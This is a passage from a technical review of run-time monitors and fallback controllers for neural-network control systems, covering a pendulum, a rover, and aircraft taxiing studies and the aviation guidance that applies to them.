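where $x$ contains the four state values and the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1, and back to the network when it falls below 0.1.

A simplified example shows why the index must include speed as well as angle. Suppose the index equals $(\theta/0.2)^2 + (\omega/2)^2$, where θ is the pole's angle from vertical in radians and ω is its angular speed in radians per second. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 1, the index is 0.5, so the network stays in control. At the same angle with ω = 1.8, the index is 1.06 and the monitor switches away from the network. The network could resume at θ = 0.04 and ω = 0.4, where the index is 0.08.

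In the published run, a push disturbed the pole and the network's commands brought it closer to falling. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again.

The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the controller every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 samples, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving 0.024 milliseconds of the controller's cycle. A range check on 128 neurons needs only 256 comparisons, so it might fit in that time, but a nearest-neighbour search probably would not.

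The safety argument has one gap, which is that a single bad command could take the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a state beyond recovery. Strictly speaking, the monitor should therefore check the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues left this check out because timing was tight and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region. They never saw the problem occur.

The second machine, the rover, drove through a corridor about 20 m long. It measures distances with LiDAR, a laser scanner. Its network turns three of these distances (ahead, left and right) into a speed and a turning rate. The monitor uses the same distances to define three zones. It limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the first zone and 1 m/s in the second. In the third, it stops the rover until a person confirms that it can continue.

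| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive towards a wall or obstacle at close to 3 m/s | Slowed in stages, no collision |
| Throw a cardboard box in front of the rover | Stop command within one 100 ms cycle |
| Double the network's output to simulate a cyberattack | Swerved more, but the monitor limited its speed and it finished without a stop |

The researchers recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but they published individual runs and gave no failure rate over many trials. The network and the monitor also depend on the same LiDAR, so a sensor fault could cause errors in both. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults.

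They also note that a monitor could read a network's internal activations, but they left this to future work. Both networks have continuous outputs, so a coverage analyzer would need one of the adaptations above.

### What triggers the fallback during taxiing

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration in which a network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline. Three conventional monitors estimate the same position from GPS, edge detection in camera images, and inertial sensors. A selector uses the estimate with the smallest expected error. If the aircraft is too far from the centreline, the system orders it to slow down or halt. The system can also act on the predicted stopping position. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids unnecessary stops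 on a runway.

A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, so it corresponds to a coverage analyzer. It only helps the aircraft recover from a temporary order to slow down or halt, and doesn't trigger the fallback. A false alarm therefore only delays the return to normal speed. If the monitor misses an unfamiliar input, the position monitors are still running. The drawback is that it gives no early warning.

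Collins Aerospace, which led the project, built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and gave the network a deliberate defect. In one test, engineers trained it only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but the presentation gives no detection or false alarm rates.

NASA's researchers chose different signals. In 2024, He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, described a monitor that reads the network's outputs, their rates of change, the aircraft's speed, the time of day and the quality of the camera image once a second. It does not use activations. Its rules include these:

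- The aircraft must not be near the right edge and heading further right for an extended time, for example ten seconds.
- The network's outputs must not jump around, or stay constant for too long.
- The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30, because the aircraft's own shadow disrupts the network later in the day.
- Control must not switch repeatedly between the same two components.

If a rule fails, the monitor checks whether another network can do the job and switches to the fallback if none can. For example, one of the two networks tolerates dirt on the lens better, so the monitor selects it when dirt covers certain parts of the image.

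Some of these rules can miss errors. The first rule uses the network's own estimates of position and heading, so it cannot detect a drift that those estimates don't show. The ten-second tolerance also allows drift, since an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and 5° off course travels 4.4 m sideways in that time.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, come closest to using a graded confidence signal to trigger a fallback. Their controller starts the fallback when an anomaly score exceeds a conformal threshold, and a coverage analyzer's deviation count could serve as that score. One of their simulations shows why the fallback is needed. An aircraft-taxiing network trained on clear mornings worked until rain began after 20 seconds, and all 20 simulated aircraft then ran off the runway.

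The fallback cannot depend on the network that has just failed. A drone that has lost its obstacle detector could descend into a tree. The controller therefore plans every normal move so that the vehicle can still reach a safe state, such as having landed in an empty field, without that network. The method limits the chance of an unsafe outcome even with a poor anomaly score, though such a score makes the controller more cautious. This guarantee depends on calibration runs that include perception failures similar to those that occur in use.

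| System | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Instability index or late command | Linear controller |
| Rover | LiDAR distances | Speed limit, then stop |
| Cofer | Current or predicted distance from the centreline | Slow down or halt |
| He and Schumann | Rules on outputs, speed, time and image quality | Another network, then fallback |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Repeated matches with activation rules | Abort |
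| Sinha and colleagues | Anomaly score above a calibrated threshold | Planned fallback without the failed network |

### Why physical checks and coverage signals fail differently

A physical check reacts to consequences. It can stop a dangerous command whether the cause is an unfamiliar image, a familiar one that the network misread, a software fault or an attack. But the danger must appear in something the sensors measure, and it may appear late. A coverage analyzer can react before the vehicle has moved off course, but only to inputs that produce unusual activations. These hypothetical cases show the difference:

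| Situation | Physical check | Coverage analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Rain begins while the aircraft is on the centreline | No alarm yet | Probable alarm |
| The network misjudges an ordinary image and the aircraft drifts | Alarm near the edge | Probably no alarm |
| A harmless new billboard stands beside the road | No alarm | Possible false alarm |
| The network misreads an ordinary red light as green | No alarm until another vehicle is close | Probably no alarm |

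The last case calls for another source of information, such as a map or a second sensor. Checks on the network's output can catch some of these errors. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a Simplex monitor for simulated driving that switches controllers when the planned path conflicts with the navigation command, such as when the network plans a left turn but the route goes right.

Activations may add little to signals that are easier to obtain. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors to predict when a driving network's planned path would be inaccurate. A monitor using internal activations had an AUROC of 0.868, while one using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path had an AUROC of 0.924. For a network that maps lanes, the figures were 0.780 with activations and 0.825 with outputs alone. These monitors learned from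 labelled failures, so the results do not directly measure how a coverage analyzer would perform. They suggest that a fair test of a coverage analyzer is whether it improves a monitor that already uses the outputs and the vehicle's state.

*SRP* (2026) argues that the internal signals of driving networks already contain early signs of danger that a small monitor can read without a second perception system.

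Given these different weaknesses, a reasonable design would let a low confidence value slow the vehicle and have only the physical check trigger a stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so even modest slowing improves safety considerably. This design would still need far fewer false alarms than the 16 a minute calculated earlier for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

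### What aviation and automotive guidance asks for

These taxiing systems draw on two aviation documents, the ASTM standard F3269, published in 2017, and 2021 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both are too old to establish what a regulator would require in 2026, so a team seeking approval would have to check the editions in force.

The ASTM standard covers unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully. According to He and Schumann, the output of an AI component counts as unassured under the standard even if its inputs are trustworthy. In what is essentially the Simplex architecture, a separately certified conventional monitor must continuously check whether the component can be trusted, and a switch must be able to hand control to an assured fallback.

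Under EASA's 2021 guidance, applicants must determine whether they have enough evidence about how the network learned and how well people can explain its behaviour. If they don't, they must establish further safeguards to mitigate the risk. He and Schumann derive their run-time rules from these two objectives. The guidance also asks for measurable guarantees of how well the network performs on new data.

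A coverage analyzer could meet part of such requirements fairly easily. Single-Range Coverage consists of simple comparisons, so engineers could verify its code by conventional means. This would prove that the code counts deviations correctly, but not that a high count indicates danger. Dario and colleagues similarly object that rules based on neuron values are opaque and uninformative from the perspective of system safety. A limit of 8 m from the centreline follows from the width of the taxiway, but a limit of ten deviating neurons has no such physical justification, so engineers would have to support it with test results.

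Run-time assurance is less developed for cars than for aircraft. In 2024, He and Schumann wrote that it was still at an early stage in the automotive field. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined lane keeping systems in production cars and found 216 seconds per driving hour in which the status read "detected" although the perception system's confidence was low. For about 48 of those seconds the driver was not in control, so the car was steering itself without warning that confidence was low.
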